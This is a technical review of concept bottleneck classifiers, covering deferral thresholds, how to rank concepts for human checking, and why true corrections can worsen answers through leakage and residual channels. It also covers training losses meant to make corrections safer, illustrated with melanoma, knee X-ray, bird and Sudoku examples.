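In *deferral*, a model passes a case to a person instead of making a prediction. The simplest rule depends on the model's confidence. *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (Joren, Marx and Ustun, 2024) sets a threshold τ for yes-or-no questions. The model predicts no if its probability of yes is below τ, predicts yes if it is above 1 − τ, and defers everything in between. With τ at 10%, a skin lesion with a 62% probability of melanoma goes to a dermatologist.

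*Coverage* is the share of cases the model decides itself, and *selective accuracy* is its accuracy on those cases. Lowering τ usually raises selective accuracy and reduces coverage, so a developer can choose the τ that gives the most coverage at the accuracy she needs. If the probabilities are calibrated, selective accuracy is at least 1 − τ, because the model only decides cases where its answer has at least that chance of being right.

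The rule fails when the model is overconfident. If the answers a model gives with 95% confidence are right only 80% of the time, one in five is wrong and no person checks any of them. One cause of overconfidence is treating an uncertain concept as certain. If the detector gives streaks a 60% probability but f receives them as present, the answer looks more certain than it is. Joren and colleagues instead average f over every combination of concept values, weighted by how likely each combination is.

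They also suggest recalibrating the probabilities after training, or setting τ by the accuracy measured on a separate set of labeled cases. Both remedies assume that later cases resemble that set, and both rely on average accuracy. Suppose 8% of the X-rays with a reported confidence of 95% come from an unfamiliar machine. If the model is right on half of those and 99% of the rest, it is right on about 95% overall and still looks calibrated. People would find such errors if they checked a random sample of the cases the model kept.

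Selective accuracy can also rise while overall accuracy falls. Suppose a model is right on 76 of the 80 cases it is most confident about and 14 of the other 20, for a total of 90 out of 100. Deferring those 20 to a person raises selective accuracy from 90% to 95%. But cases that are hard for the model tend to be hard for people too, and if the person gets only 13 of the 20 right, the total falls from 90 to 89.

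*Learned deferral* tries to avoid this by also modeling where the person is strong. It needs training cases that include the person's answer as well as the true one. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe the standard setup, which they credit to work from 2018 and 2020. Every wrong answer costs 1, whoever gives it, and in their version each deferral costs an extra λ. The expected cost is lowest if the system defers a case whenever

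P(person is right) − P(model is right) > λ.

Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right on each of two scans, and λ is 0.05. The doctor is right on 90% of scans like the first and 60% of scans like the second. A confidence threshold treats both scans the same way, but learned deferral sends her only the first.

Learned deferral can catch even confident errors, but only if the training data contain enough similar cases that the model gets wrong and people get right. It also learns the strengths of the people who supplied the answers, which their replacements may not share. The choice of λ matters too. In a test on synthetic data, Pugnana and colleagues found that with λ below 0.05 the system handed every case to the simulated person, so its perfect accuracy came entirely from that person.

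### Which concepts to check

Shin and colleagues compared six ways of ranking the concepts within a case. Here ĉ is the predicted probability that a concept is present, and ŷ is the model's set of probabilities for the possible answers. ŷ₀ is what those probabilities would become if a person set the concept to absent, and ŷ₁ is what they would become if the person set it to present.

- *Random order* is the baseline.
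- *Concept uncertainty* is the entropy of the prediction, −ĉ log ĉ − (1 − ĉ) log(1 − ĉ). It is highest when ĉ is 0.5.
- *Contribution to the answer* is Σⱼ |ĉ × ∂fⱼ/∂ĉ|, where fⱼ is the model's output for answer j. For a single output that is a weighted sum of the concepts, this is ĉ times the size of the concept's weight.
- *Expected change in the answer* is (1 − ĉ) × D(ŷ₀, ŷ) + ĉ × D(ŷ₁, ŷ). D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another.
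- *Expected drop in uncertainty* is H(ŷ) − (1 − ĉ) × H(ŷ₀) − ĉ × H(ŷ₁), where H is entropy.
- *Actual concept error* is |ĉ − c|. Nobody can use it in practice, because it requires the true value c, but it gives an idea of how much better a ranking could be.

The other criteria beat random order in almost all of the main comparisons. On photographs of skin disease, expected change did best, though its lead over random order was smaller than the gains on the bird data. Ranking by actual error did very well on every dataset, so there is room for better criteria.

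None of the usable criteria works well in every setting. On the bird data, expected drop in uncertainty did worse than random order when f had been trained on predicted concepts instead of true ones. On synthetic data with very noisy inputs, concept uncertainty did worse than other criteria, perhaps because a poor detector's confidence doesn't reliably show where its errors are. The bird results also depend on using species-level labels. When Shin and colleagues used labels for individual photographs, corrections in random order or by uncertainty didn't reduce the error at all.

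Computing time is rarely a reason to prefer a simple criterion. Expected change requires 2k + 2 runs of f for k concepts, or 226 for the 112 bird attributes. At the speeds Shin and colleagues measured, all 226 runs take about 7 milliseconds, while an annotator took about 0.7 seconds per attribute.

### Three concepts worked by hand

A small example shows how far the criteria can disagree. A model computes the probability of melanoma as

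0.10 + 0.10 × dots + 0.40 × streaks + 0.30 × irregular vessels.

For one lesion, the model gives a 50% chance of dots, 90% of streaks and 40% of irregular vessels. The probability of melanoma is therefore 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.63. If the model rounds each concept to present or absent, its chance of being wrong is 50% for dots, 10% for streaks and 40% for irregular vessels.

| | Dots | Streaks | Irregular vessels |
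|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the model has the concept wrong | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Weight | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Time to check | 10 seconds | 20 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Contribution (ĉ × weight) | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Expected change in the probability | 0.05 | 0.072 | 0.144 |
| Expected change per minute | 0.30 | 0.216 | 0.144 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, expected change here is the average absolute change in the probability of melanoma. For the vessels, there is a 40% chance that it rises by 0.18 and a 60% chance that it falls by 0.12, which gives 0.072 + 0.072 = 0.144. (The Kullback-Leibler version also ranks the vessels first.)

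A person who checks the most uncertain variable first would start with the dots. Ranking the variables by their contribution to the prediction puts the streaks first, and ranking them by how much checking is expected to change the prediction puts the vessels first. Dividing that expected change by the checking time puts the dots first again.

The best choice depends on the purpose of the check. If any probability above 50% counts as melanoma, checking the streaks is the only single check that can change the answer, because the probability falls to 0.27 if they are absent. The streaks are also the concept the model is least likely to have wrong. If the purpose is to settle a deferred case, and the model must reach 80% confidence, only checking the vessels can settle it, because finding them raises the probability to 0.81. Checking the dots can do neither, even though it has the highest expected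 change per minute.

### Groups, batches and prices

People can also correct whole groups of related attributes at once, as in the 13 corrections per photograph from the previous section. Shin and colleagues had to correct 7 of the 28 groups to halve the error when they chose groups by uncertainty, and 11 when they chose at random. For the same number of corrections, correcting individual attributes generally reduced the error more than correcting groups, probably because attributes within a group overlap.

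Seven groups contain about 28 attributes on average, while 12 attributes were enough when chosen one by one. But checking those 12 may require a person to look at up to 12 different features of the bird. If looking takes most of the time, correcting by group may be faster.

People can also check some cases more than others. With 300 checks to make on 100 photographs, they could make three on each photograph or ten on each of the 30 hardest. Shin and colleagues found that sharing a fixed total of checks across a batch worked at least as well as giving every photograph the same number, and often better. The cases have to be available together, so this suits a day's routine scans better than patients who arrive one at a time.

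Some concepts cost more to check than others. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, rank concepts by

score = α × uncertainty + β × influence on the answer − γ × cost.

They rescale each part of the score to between 0 and 1 and tune the weights α, β and γ on labeled cases. The system requests the concept with the highest score, recomputes the answer and repeats until it reaches the budget. For chest X-rays, they consulted experts and set the labeling effort at 1 for very easy findings, 3 for moderately difficult ones and 10 for very difficult ones. For example, a layperson can spot a fracture, but some other findings need a radiologist.

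This policy beat a fixed order of questions on birds, chest X-rays and knees, and taking the cost of questions into account gave better results for the same total cost. The size of the benefit is less clear, because Chauhan and colleagues put the gain from five questions at 5–10% in their abstract but at 20–25% in their results.

Their measure of influence compares the current probability of the leading answer with its average after the check, so possible rises and falls can cancel out. In the melanoma example, checking the vessels has a 40% chance of raising the probability to 0.81 and a 60% chance of lowering it to 0.51. The average is 0.63, the same as before the check. This weakness makes influence zero for every concept in that model, because the model is a plain weighted sum. The models that Chauhan and colleagues tested were not plain weighted sums, and on the bird data, combining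 uncertainty and influence worked better than using either alone.

A more practical problem is that a person may not be able to answer the questions, because concepts that are uncertain for a model are often hard for people to see too. For one photograph, the questions under the fixed order were about the bird's bill shape and wing color, which the picture showed fairly clearly. Under the new policy, they were about the color under the tail, which was in shadow, and the shape of the closed wings. The oracle could answer from its species-level labels, but a person with only the photograph might not be able to.

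Pugnana and colleagues address this by applying learned deferral to single concepts. Their model can defer any concept, the final answer or both, depending on whether the person or the model is more likely to be right about each. But their training objective counts every concept error equally, whether or not the answer depends on it. Such a model might defer the dots to a doctor because she is good at seeing them, even though only the streaks could change the diagnosis. Ranking by expected change accounts for the effect on the answer, but it assumes that the person is always right.

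A reviewer's accuracy on the concepts she will be asked to check matters more than her overall accuracy, as an experiment by Skirzyński and colleagues shows. They had a simulated expert and a language model correct the concepts of their fictional robots. Both were right about 80% of the time overall, but the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the gain that perfect corrections would have brought, and the language model's only 11%. The language model was no better than chance at spotting knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. When the researchers swapped the two reviewers' answers on knees alone, the gains swapped too.

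### Checking 27 conditions on a Sudoku board

Some decisions require many conditions to hold at once, such as whether a form is complete. Skirzyński and colleagues' Sudoku task, described in the section on measurement, is one example. Its concepts are the 27 rules for a board's rows, columns and blocks, and a single wrong concept can make a valid board look invalid.

Small errors therefore add up quickly. If each of the 27 detectors is wrong 1% of the time and the errors are independent, about 24% of valid boards look invalid (1 − 0.99²⁷). Real errors tend to cluster, because one misread digit can affect a row, a column and a block together. On sharp images, the concepts were 97.5% accurate. Independent errors at that rate would affect about half the boards, but only 25.4% had a wrong concept. On blurry images, accuracy was 92.3%, and 58.7% of boards had a wrong concept.

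At the required accuracy of 99%, an ordinary network without concepts could decide 2.6% of the sharp boards and 4.3% of the blurry ones. The concept bottleneck model decided far more. Simulated people then checked rules on the boards it deferred, starting with the rules expected to have the largest effect relative to the effort of checking them. Work saved is the share of boards decided minus the effort spent on these checks.

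| Rules checked per deferred board | Sharp: boards decided | Sharp: work saved | Blurry: boards decided | Blurry: work saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 79.8% | 58.8% | 58.8% |
| Up to 1 | 81.8% | 81.0% | 64.7% | 63.2% |
| Up to 3 | 84.0% | 81.9% | 70.6% | 66.6% |
| All 27 | 88.5% | 74.5% | 88.5% | 66.6% |

On the blurry images, going from three checks to all 27 let the model decide another 17.9% of boards, but the extra checks took just as much work, so the work saved stayed the same. On the sharp images, the same change let the model decide 4.5% more boards but required 11.9% more checking. The results on sharp images vary a lot between training runs, so their exact ranking is uncertain.

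Many of the extra checks were wasted on boards that no number of checks could settle. The model learned from examples only an approximation of how to combine the 27 rules. Even with every rule checked, it gave boards that broke two rules an average 89% probability of being valid, and boards that broke four rules 54%, although all these boards were certainly invalid. A concept embedding model's predictions were more certain for such boards, and on sharp images it saved 86.1% of the work with every rule checked, compared with 80.5% with up to three checked.

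When the rule is known, as in Sudoku, a developer can write it into f instead of having the model learn it. One confirmed violation is then enough to classify the board as invalid. In a separate test, flipping up to 30% of the training labels did not affect a model with the rule written in, but a model that had to learn the rule lost about five points of accuracy.

Skirzyński and colleagues also count work in a way that makes full checking look worse. If a board remains undecided, they add a complete human review to the checks already made, even though someone who has verified all 27 rules already knows whether the board is valid. Without this double counting, checking everything on the sharp images could save up to 86% of the work, compared with about 84% for three checks. Counting both makes more sense for melanoma, where a doctor who has confirmed every visible pattern still has to make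 the diagnosis.

The best number of checks also depends on the accuracy target. At 90% or 95%, checking every rule saved at least as much work as checking three for all the concept-based designs. At 99%, the best number for the standard model was three on sharp images and eight on blurry ones. A developer can find this number in advance by trying several values on a separate set of labeled boards. In the experiment, choosing it this way saved only about half a percentage point less work than the best choice in hindsight.

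## Why a true correction can leave the answer wrong

A person can check the right concept and enter its true value, yet the answer may not change, or may go from right to wrong. One cause, as already discussed, is that the list of concepts leaves out something the answer depends on, which limits how much corrections can help. The other causes lie in how the model uses the concepts it has, and a developer can look for signs of each before anyone relies on the model.

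### The answer hardly depends on the concept

If f gives a concept almost no weight, correcting that concept can't change the answer much. The restricted robot model gave knees a weight of zero, which anyone could see by looking at its weights. The problem is harder to see in models that represent each concept as a list of numbers.

Skirzyński and colleagues tested one of these, a *probabilistic concept bottleneck model*. When a person marks a concept as present or absent, the model replaces the numbers it computed from the image with a fixed list for "present" or "absent". It learns those two lists by matching them to its own concept detector. If the detector can't distinguish robots with knees from robots without them, the two lists come out nearly identical, so f receives almost the same input whichever one the person chooses.

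When tested on the rule under which 87.5% of robots are Glorps, this model called every robot a Glorp. That made it 87.5% accurate, and correcting one concept per robot didn't change its accuracy. One correction per robot had raised the standard model's accuracy from 83.9% to 95.2%. A developer who compared the two models' accuracy before any correction would have picked this one, even though it gives an expert almost no way to catch the rare Drents.

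A model with this problem gives the same answer whichever value a person enters. To check for this, a developer can flip each concept in a set of test cases and count how many answers change, which doesn't require labels. A developer who has labels should also try entering deliberately wrong values, as Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) did in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*. If the wrong values don't make the answers less accurate, the model is probably basing them on something other than the concepts.

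### A second route from the image to the answer

A *residual channel* is a path by which information from the input reaches the answer without passing through the named concepts. Developers often add one on purpose because their list of concepts is incomplete. In a *hybrid* concept bottleneck model, f receives the concept values and some unnamed numbers computed from the image. When a doctor corrects a concept, f receives her new value but the same unnamed numbers as before.

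If f relies mainly on the old evidence, her correction will have little effect. It can even make a right answer wrong. Suppose f has to predict only whether the knee has a spur, and a detector gets this wrong on 100 of 1,000 films. The residual channel is a single bit that equals 1 on exactly those 100 films. In training, f learns to keep the detector's output when the bit is 0 and to reverse it when the bit is 1.

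| Films | True finding | Detector | Bit | Answer before correction | Answer after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | Spur | Spur | 0 | Spur | Spur |
| 450 | No spur | No spur | 0 | No spur | No spur |
| 50 | Spur | No spur | 1 | Spur | No spur |
| 50 | No spur | Spur | 1 | No spur | Spur |

The model starts out always right, because the bit is 1 on the 100 films where the detector is wrong, and f reverses the detector's value on those films. A doctor then replaces the detector's value with the true one on each of them. The bit is still 1, so f reverses the true values, and accuracy falls from 100% to 90% even though every correction was true. If the system had also reset the bit to 0, all the answers would have stayed right.

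No real network has such a perfect record of its own errors, but it may pick up hints of them, for example that a film comes from a machine on which the detector often fails. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, suggest that f can come to depend on particular combinations of predicted concepts and residual information, including the detector's mistakes. The sign of this is that corrections do harm in cases where the detector was wrong but the answer was right.

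They call the rise in error *intervention harm* and define it for any set S of corrected concepts:

harm(S) = expected error with the concepts in S set to their true values − expected error with no correction

With the residual channel held fixed, correcting S is harmful if it raises the expected error and safe otherwise. In the two-bit example, the expected error rises from 0 to 0.1, so the harm is 0.1. Because harm is an average, a safe correction can still make some individual answers worse.

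### Information hidden in a concept's score

A model without a residual channel can still carry extra information in its concept scores. Suppose the list includes spurs but not cysts, and a jointly trained g scores a spur at 0.95 when the knee also has cysts and 0.75 when it doesn't. Both scores round to "present", so the concept looks perfectly accurate. But f has learned to call a knee severe when the spur score is above 0.85, so in effect it uses that score to detect cysts.

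A doctor looks at a knee with a spur and no cysts, agrees that there is a spur and enters 1. The model had already found the spur and classified the knee correctly, but it now wrongly classifies the knee as severe because her entry erased the difference between 0.75 and 0.95.

This is leakage, and researchers measure it by comparing what the predicted concept and the true concept reveal about the answer. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, use this formula for concept i:

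leakage = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about the other. If the true value of "spur" removes 20% of the uncertainty about the grade and the predicted score removes 35%, the leakage is 0.15. A similar formula for pairs of concepts would show whether the spur score also tracks joint narrowing. Moreau and colleagues found that, in a classifier of news articles and their pictures, poorly detected concepts leaked the most information about the answer.

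### Concepts labeled by a machine

Labeling concepts by hand is expensive, so developers often have a model do it. Skirzyński and colleagues tried this with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. They trained *label-free* concept bottleneck models on three sets of robot concepts and then corrected the concepts with true values. They also trained label-free models on the skin lesions and on 25 species of birds.

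| Label-free model | No correction | Up to one concept | A few concepts | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, concepts that annotators would list | 71.9% | 60.8% | 57.3% (up to 3) | 53.6% |
| Robots, concepts proposed by a language model | 72.7% | 66.6% | 64.3% (up to 3) | 64.1% |
| Robots, single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 71.1% | 68.6% (up to 3) | 68.4% |
| Skin lesions | 69.7% | 62.4% | 60.2% (up to 5) | 68.8% |
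| Birds | 84.8% | 83.6% | 83.3% (up to 10) | 44.5% |

True corrections lowered accuracy in every row. In the first row, accuracy fell from 71.9% to little better than a coin toss. The model with the same twelve concepts and human labels had improved from 77.6% to 85.7%.

In the bird results, which come from a single training run, full correction lowered the label-free model's accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5% and raised that of the model trained on human labels from 39.6% to 70.6%. The label-free model is therefore much the better choice if nobody will correct the concepts, but the worse one if experts will check all of them.

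Automating the corrections as well made the results even worse. When a small language model from 2025 corrected the concepts another language model had proposed, accuracy on the robots fell from 72.7% to 41.1%.

### Feeding a model its own answers

To find out why true values did so much damage, Skirzyński and colleagues ran the corrections again with the model's own answers. They took each concept that the procedure had selected for correction, rounded the model's predicted probability to present or absent, and entered the result as if a person had supplied it. Nobody has changed the model's mind about any concept, so a loss of accuracy must come from the act of overwriting. The effect of a correction then splits into two parts:

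effect of true corrections = effect of overwriting + effect of the new values

The own-answer run measures the effect of overwriting, and subtracting that from the total change gives the effect of the new values. The table shows the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for only the robots selected for correction. Each figure is an average of the results of correcting up to one, up to three and all concepts.

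| Model and concepts | True corrections | Overwriting | New values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, human labels | +27.7 | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| Concept embedding model, human labels | +9.3 | −18.0 | +27.3 |
| Probabilistic model, human labels | −6.7 | −17.7 | +11.0 |
| Label-free model, CLIP labels | −14.7 | −11.3 | −3.4 |
| Label-free model, concepts from a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 | 0.0 |

In the label-free models, overwriting accounts for most or all of the loss. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that these models relied on leakage, which any correction removes. The further 3.4 points lost with CLIP's labels may have a different cause. If CLIP labels "pointy feet" differently from the true labels, f has learned what CLIP's labels imply about a robot, so the true value can lead it to a wrong prediction.

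Overwriting also lowers performance in models that benefit from correction overall. The concept embedding model loses 18 points from overwriting but gains 27 from the new values. The probabilistic model loses almost as much and gains only 11. A developer who saw only that model's total might conclude that the expert's corrections were useless, when the problem is how the model incorporates them.

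The test can't show that leakage is the only reason overwriting hurts. The label-free model replaces a score with the 5th or 95th percentile of the scores seen in training, the same ad hoc choice that Koh and colleagues made for their bird model. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) objects that this choice ignores how often each score occurs, so the value entered can be far from a typical score for a concept that is present. Some of the damage could therefore come from extreme inputs instead of lost information. To tell which, a developer could enter the average score of cases where the model finds the concept present. If accuracy still falls, lost information is the likelier cause.

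### Correcting some concepts and not others

People rarely correct every concept, and correcting only some can make the prediction worse than correcting none. This can happen even in a strict bottleneck with no leakage. For example, the severity score from the first section is 0.2 + 0.9 × spurs + 1.1 × narrowing, so a knee with a spur and no narrowing scores 1.1, which is grade 1. If the model wrongly reports narrowing and no spur, the score is 1.3, which is also grade 1. If the doctor then corrects only the spur, the score rises to 2.2 and the grade becomes 2. If she corrects the narrowing too, the grade returns to 1.

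Partial correction can also produce a combination of values that never occurred in training, like the contradictory tumor measurements in *TRACE*. This makes f's output unpredictable.

The sign of this problem is an intervention curve that dips and then recovers, or one whose shape depends heavily on the order of the corrections. For example, the label-free skin model's accuracy fell by almost ten points after up to two corrections per lesion, but ended less than one point below its starting value once every concept was correct.

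A dip can also have other causes. In an *energy-based* concept bottleneck model, Skirzyński and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 86.9% to 83.4% after one correction, then rise to 93.7% after all of them. That model predicts from the image until someone corrects a concept, and from the concepts afterwards, so the first correction replaces a good source of information with a worse one. The model also had almost no leakage by the formula above (0.002, compared with 0.052 for the standard model), so a low leakage score doesn't guarantee safe corrections.

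Verghese and colleagues therefore separate *partial harm*, where people correct only some of the listed concepts, from *full harm*, where they correct all of them. If the list is incomplete, even full correction is partial in a sense, because the missing factors stay uncorrected. Neither kind of harm can occur if correcting one more concept never raises the expected error, whichever concepts people have already corrected. The number of possible sets to test grows from 32 with 5 concepts to about 10¹⁵ with 50, where a developer can only test a sample.

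Verghese and colleagues also asked whether incomplete concept lists make harm more likely. They generated data in which the answer depended on 5 listed concepts and 2 to 15 unlisted ones, and varied how much the unlisted ones counted. They trained 10,500 hybrid models and corrected the five listed concepts in all 120 orders. When the unlisted concepts counted for more, correcting all five listed concepts did more harm, and more of the orders were harmful at some point. The worst harm from correcting only some of the five did not change. Among models with no special training, 84% of orders were harmful at some point.

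They drew up 80 lists of 50 bird attributes each. They measured a list's incompleteness as the share of uncertainty about the species that remained after a simple classifier received the true values of all 50. This share ranged from 60% to 86%, so none of the lists was close to complete. Less complete lists again tended to have more harm of every kind, but the relationships were modest. When incompleteness was one standard deviation higher, full harm was on average 0.13 standard deviations higher and the worst partial harm was 0.08 higher.

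The harm on birds was also small. Without special training, full correction raised the average error by 0.02 on a logarithmic scale, which is like lowering the probability of the right species from 50% to 49%. Training the models to do well after full correction (covered in the next section) removed this harm, but 91% of the sampled orders still passed through a harmful state. That 91% includes very small harms, because Verghese and colleagues counted any increase in error above one hundred-millionth, and the worst increase averaged only 0.005.

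The evidence that incompleteness itself causes harm is stronger for the generated data, where the researchers controlled incompleteness directly. The bird lists differ in more than completeness. They also use the noisy labels for individual photographs, so some of the "true" values the researchers entered were probably wrong.

### Should developers remove leakage?

Almudévar and colleagues argue that a true correction can leave the answer wrong because of how concept scores are trained. Training requires each score to predict its concept, but the usual method doesn't stop the score from encoding other information too, and in principle it could encode the whole image. Changing the score may then change several things at once, and the person correcting it can't know what she has altered.

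The researchers demonstrated the problem with a model that had to name the shape of simple objects in computer-generated pictures. The concepts were other properties of the picture that reveal almost nothing about shape, yet an ordinary concept bottleneck model named the shape with 100% accuracy. Its concept scores also removed about a fifth of the uncertainty about the object's orientation, which was neither a listed concept nor relevant to the task. When the researchers penalized everything in a score that the true concept couldn't account for, the information about orientation disappeared. With the strongest penalty, accuracy on shape fell to 30%.

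Almudévar and colleagues don't regard that fall as a loss, since the extra accuracy came from information the model was not supposed to use. Accuracy fell less on photographs, where the concepts are more informative. On birds, it was 77.6% for the ordinary model, 77.4% with a medium penalty and 73.5% with a strong one. Models with a low or medium penalty also improved the most when people corrected their concepts, while the ordinary model's error sometimes rose as more concepts were corrected. On photographs of animals, where there was little leakage, all the methods responded to corrections about equally well, as we would expect if leakage caused the difference.

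Huang and colleagues also want concept scores to rest on the right evidence, but they look further inside the network. Their measure of *representation integrity* is high when the units that respond to a concept form one group and the group responds mainly to that concept. They trained a model to score higher on this measure and compared it with a standard model and a concept embedding model. True corrections helped the trained model more than the embedding model, and deliberately wrong corrections hurt it more.

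This is weak evidence that integrity is the explanation. The standard model had a lower integrity score than the new one on all three datasets, but true corrections helped it at least as much. Each result comes from one training run, and Huang and colleagues describe the link as an association. Greater responsiveness also has a drawback if the people making the corrections are often wrong.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues the opposite. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses only those concepts will be inaccurate, and few people will want it, however good its explanations are. With 22 bird concepts, a strict model of this kind was right on 47.6% of photographs. A hybrid model that used the same concepts plus 500 unnamed numbers was right on 73.3%. Its training had rewarded accuracy when every concept was correct. The two models predicted the concepts about equally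 well. After several corrections, the hybrid was more accurate than the strict model with all 22 concepts correct.

He also checked whether the hybrid used the concepts differently. For each species, he listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. On average, the strict model and the hybrid shared 4.3 of the five, although the hybrid had 522 inputs. Two strict models from different training runs shared 4.5. Without the special training, the hybrid shared only 2.0 with the strict model, and large hybrids of that kind barely responded to corrections. Large weights on the unnamed inputs are thus another sign that predictions depend on a residual channel in place of the concepts.

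Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. *Sufficiency* means that the residual part holds the information about the answer that is in the image but not in the listed concepts. *Localization* means that a concept's information about the answer is in the part that a correction changes. Corrections would seem to be safe in a model that meets both conditions.

Verghese and colleagues prove that correcting a model's concepts can do unlimited harm even when the model meets localization exactly and comes as close to sufficiency as one likes.

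The proof uses a setup like the two-bit example. It has one listed concept C and one unlisted factor U, each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the answer is C + bU for some number b above 1. The residual bit is 1 if the detector's output differs from U and 0 if they match. The model can compute U from the residual bit and the detector's output, so it always gets U right and gets C wrong only when the detector does.

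Suppose b is 3 and C and U are both 1, so the answer is 4. The detector wrongly outputs 0. The bit is 1 because 0 differs from U, so the model infers that U is 1 and answers 0 + 3 = 3, which is off by 1. A person then corrects the concept to 1. The bit is still 1, so the model now infers that U differs from 1 and must be 0. It answers 1 + 0 = 1, which is off by 3. The squared error in such cases rises from 1 to 9. If the detector is wrong 10% of the time, the average squared error rises from 0.1 to 0.9. In general, correction raises the average squared error by (b² − 1) × the detector's error rate, and this increase has no upper limit because b can be any size.

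The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often harm occurs. In this construction, the model is wrong in the same cases before and after correction, but its errors are larger afterward. Coming close to sufficiency also requires a detector that is rarely wrong, so large harm must then come from rare but enormous errors. The two-bit example is less extreme but in one way more worrying, because it meets both conditions exactly and correction still turns right answers into wrong ones.

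The theorem doesn't refute the case for leakage either. Espinosa Zarlenga, who also co-wrote the paper with the theorem, had already written that no property of the concept scores alone can ensure that corrections work, because whether they work also depends on f. He accepts that leakage can make corrections much less effective when new cases differ from the training data, as they might at a hospital with different machines, but he leaves this concern aside.

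Much of the disagreement is about what to do when the concepts carry too little information to determine the answer. If they nearly determine it, a moderate penalty on leakage reduces accuracy only slightly and makes corrections more dependable. Otherwise, removing leakage produces a model that is often wrong and that corrections can't fix. Almudévar and colleagues found that, for every model they used, corrections made little difference on the pictures of simple objects. A developer in that situation can add concepts or accept some leakage. If she accepts it, she should run the own-answer test and try partial corrections in many random orders, including on cases from a place not represented in the training data.

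## Making a correction reach the answer, related variables and later cases

Developers usually train a concept bottleneck model without showing it any corrections, so whether it responds well to one is partly luck. They can instead simulate corrections during training. They can also let one correction change related concepts, or store it and apply it to later cases. Spreading a correction in these ways saves people work, but it changes values that nobody has checked.

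### Training with simulated corrections

The usual training loss penalizes wrong answers that follow from the model's own concept predictions, but it doesn't reward better answers after a person corrects those predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga, Collins and colleagues (2023) changed this for a concept embedding model in *Learning to Receive Help*. Such a model computes two lists of numbers for each concept in an image, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the probability it gives that the concept is present. A correction replaces the mixture with one of the two lists.

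In each training step, a program plays the expert. It sets each concept to its true value with a probability of 25%, then corrects up to six more, one after another. If T is the number of these further corrections, the loss for the answer is

(error before them + γᵀ × error after them) / (1 + γᵀ).

Because γ is slightly above 1, the penalty for a wrong answer increases with the number of corrections the model has received. With γ at 1.1, the value used in most of the experiments, the error after the corrections gets 52% of the weight if T is 1 and 62% if T is 5. An older method also corrected random concepts during training, but it penalized a wrong answer equally after any number of corrections.

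The model also learns which concept to request next. The training data contain every label, so the program can compute which concept's true value would most raise the probability of the right answer. The loss penalizes the model for requesting any other concept.

After random corrections to about a quarter of the concepts, the new model's accuracy rose by roughly 10% on the birds and the celebrity faces. With many corrections in random order, it did better than a standard concept embedding model for which an oracle picked the best concept to correct at every step. When nobody made corrections, the special training lowered accuracy only slightly, to 78.0% on the birds, compared with 79.0% for the standard model. A version trained only with randomly chosen corrections improved less, so learning what to request during training contributed to the gain.

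However, the concept predictions on the birds became less accurate as the researchers gave more weight to choosing the best concept. The model also became more responsive to wrong corrections, which matters because the main tests used only correct ones. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found more leakage in it than in the standard models. They suggest this leakage may be beneficial, because both lists of numbers come from the image and can still carry useful information after a correction.

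### Penalizing harmful steps

Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid models, which have a residual channel, with two extra losses. The first, which comes from earlier work by Espinosa Zarlenga, is the expected error once every listed concept has its true value:

L_int = E[error of f(c, z)].

Here c stands for the true concepts and z for the residual numbers, which stay as they were. This loss ignores what happens when a person corrects only some of the concepts, so they added a second one:

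L_mono = E[max(0, error after correcting S and i − error after correcting S)].

S is a random set of concepts that the program has already corrected, and i is one more concept. Suppose the error on one film is 0.5 at the start, 0.7 after a doctor corrects the spur, 0.4 after she corrects the narrowing and 0.2 after she corrects a third finding. L_int counts only the final error of 0.2. L_mono penalizes the rise from 0.5 to 0.7 and ignores the two falls.

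The full training loss is the ordinary loss for answers and concepts plus a weighted amount of each new loss. Checking every possible step would take too long, so the program draws five at random for each training batch. L_mono can change the residual numbers and f but can't directly change the concept predictions. Otherwise the model could reduce the penalty by predicting the concepts less faithfully.

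On the 80 lists of bird attributes from the previous section, 91.2% of sampled correction orders contained a harmful step with L_int alone, compared with 51.4% when L_mono was added. Adding L_mono also cut the worst rise in error from an average of 0.0054 to 0.0004. A rise of 0.0004 is small, like lowering the probability of the right species from 50% to 49.98%. Accuracy before any correction was 77.9% with neither loss, 78.2% with L_int and 78.1% with both.

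This is good evidence that the losses make corrections safer, but they didn't make corrections very useful. With L_int, setting all 50 attributes to their labels reduced the average error by only 0.0019, which is like raising the probability of the right species from 50% to 50.1%. Noisy labels may partly explain this. It may also be because neither loss requires the answer to depend on the concepts. A model that ignored the concepts and predicted well from the residual channel alone would have a low L_int and an L_mono of zero. A developer should therefore check how much corrections improve the answer as well as how often they harm it.

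L_int also raised the squared error of the concept predictions by about 10%, and adding L_mono undid about two-thirds of that increase. The simulated corrections came in random order, while real users may start with the concepts that look most doubtful.

### Limiting what the concepts carry

Developers can also make answers depend on the named concepts by limiting what else the concept scores carry. One version of the training in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* minimizes, apart from a constant,

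error in the answer + error in the concepts + β × I(x; ĉ).

The last term is a penalty that grows with the amount of information the concept scores contain about the image. Accurate scores must contain some of this information, so lowering the penalty too far would increase the errors. The model does best by keeping the information that helps it predict the concepts and the answer.

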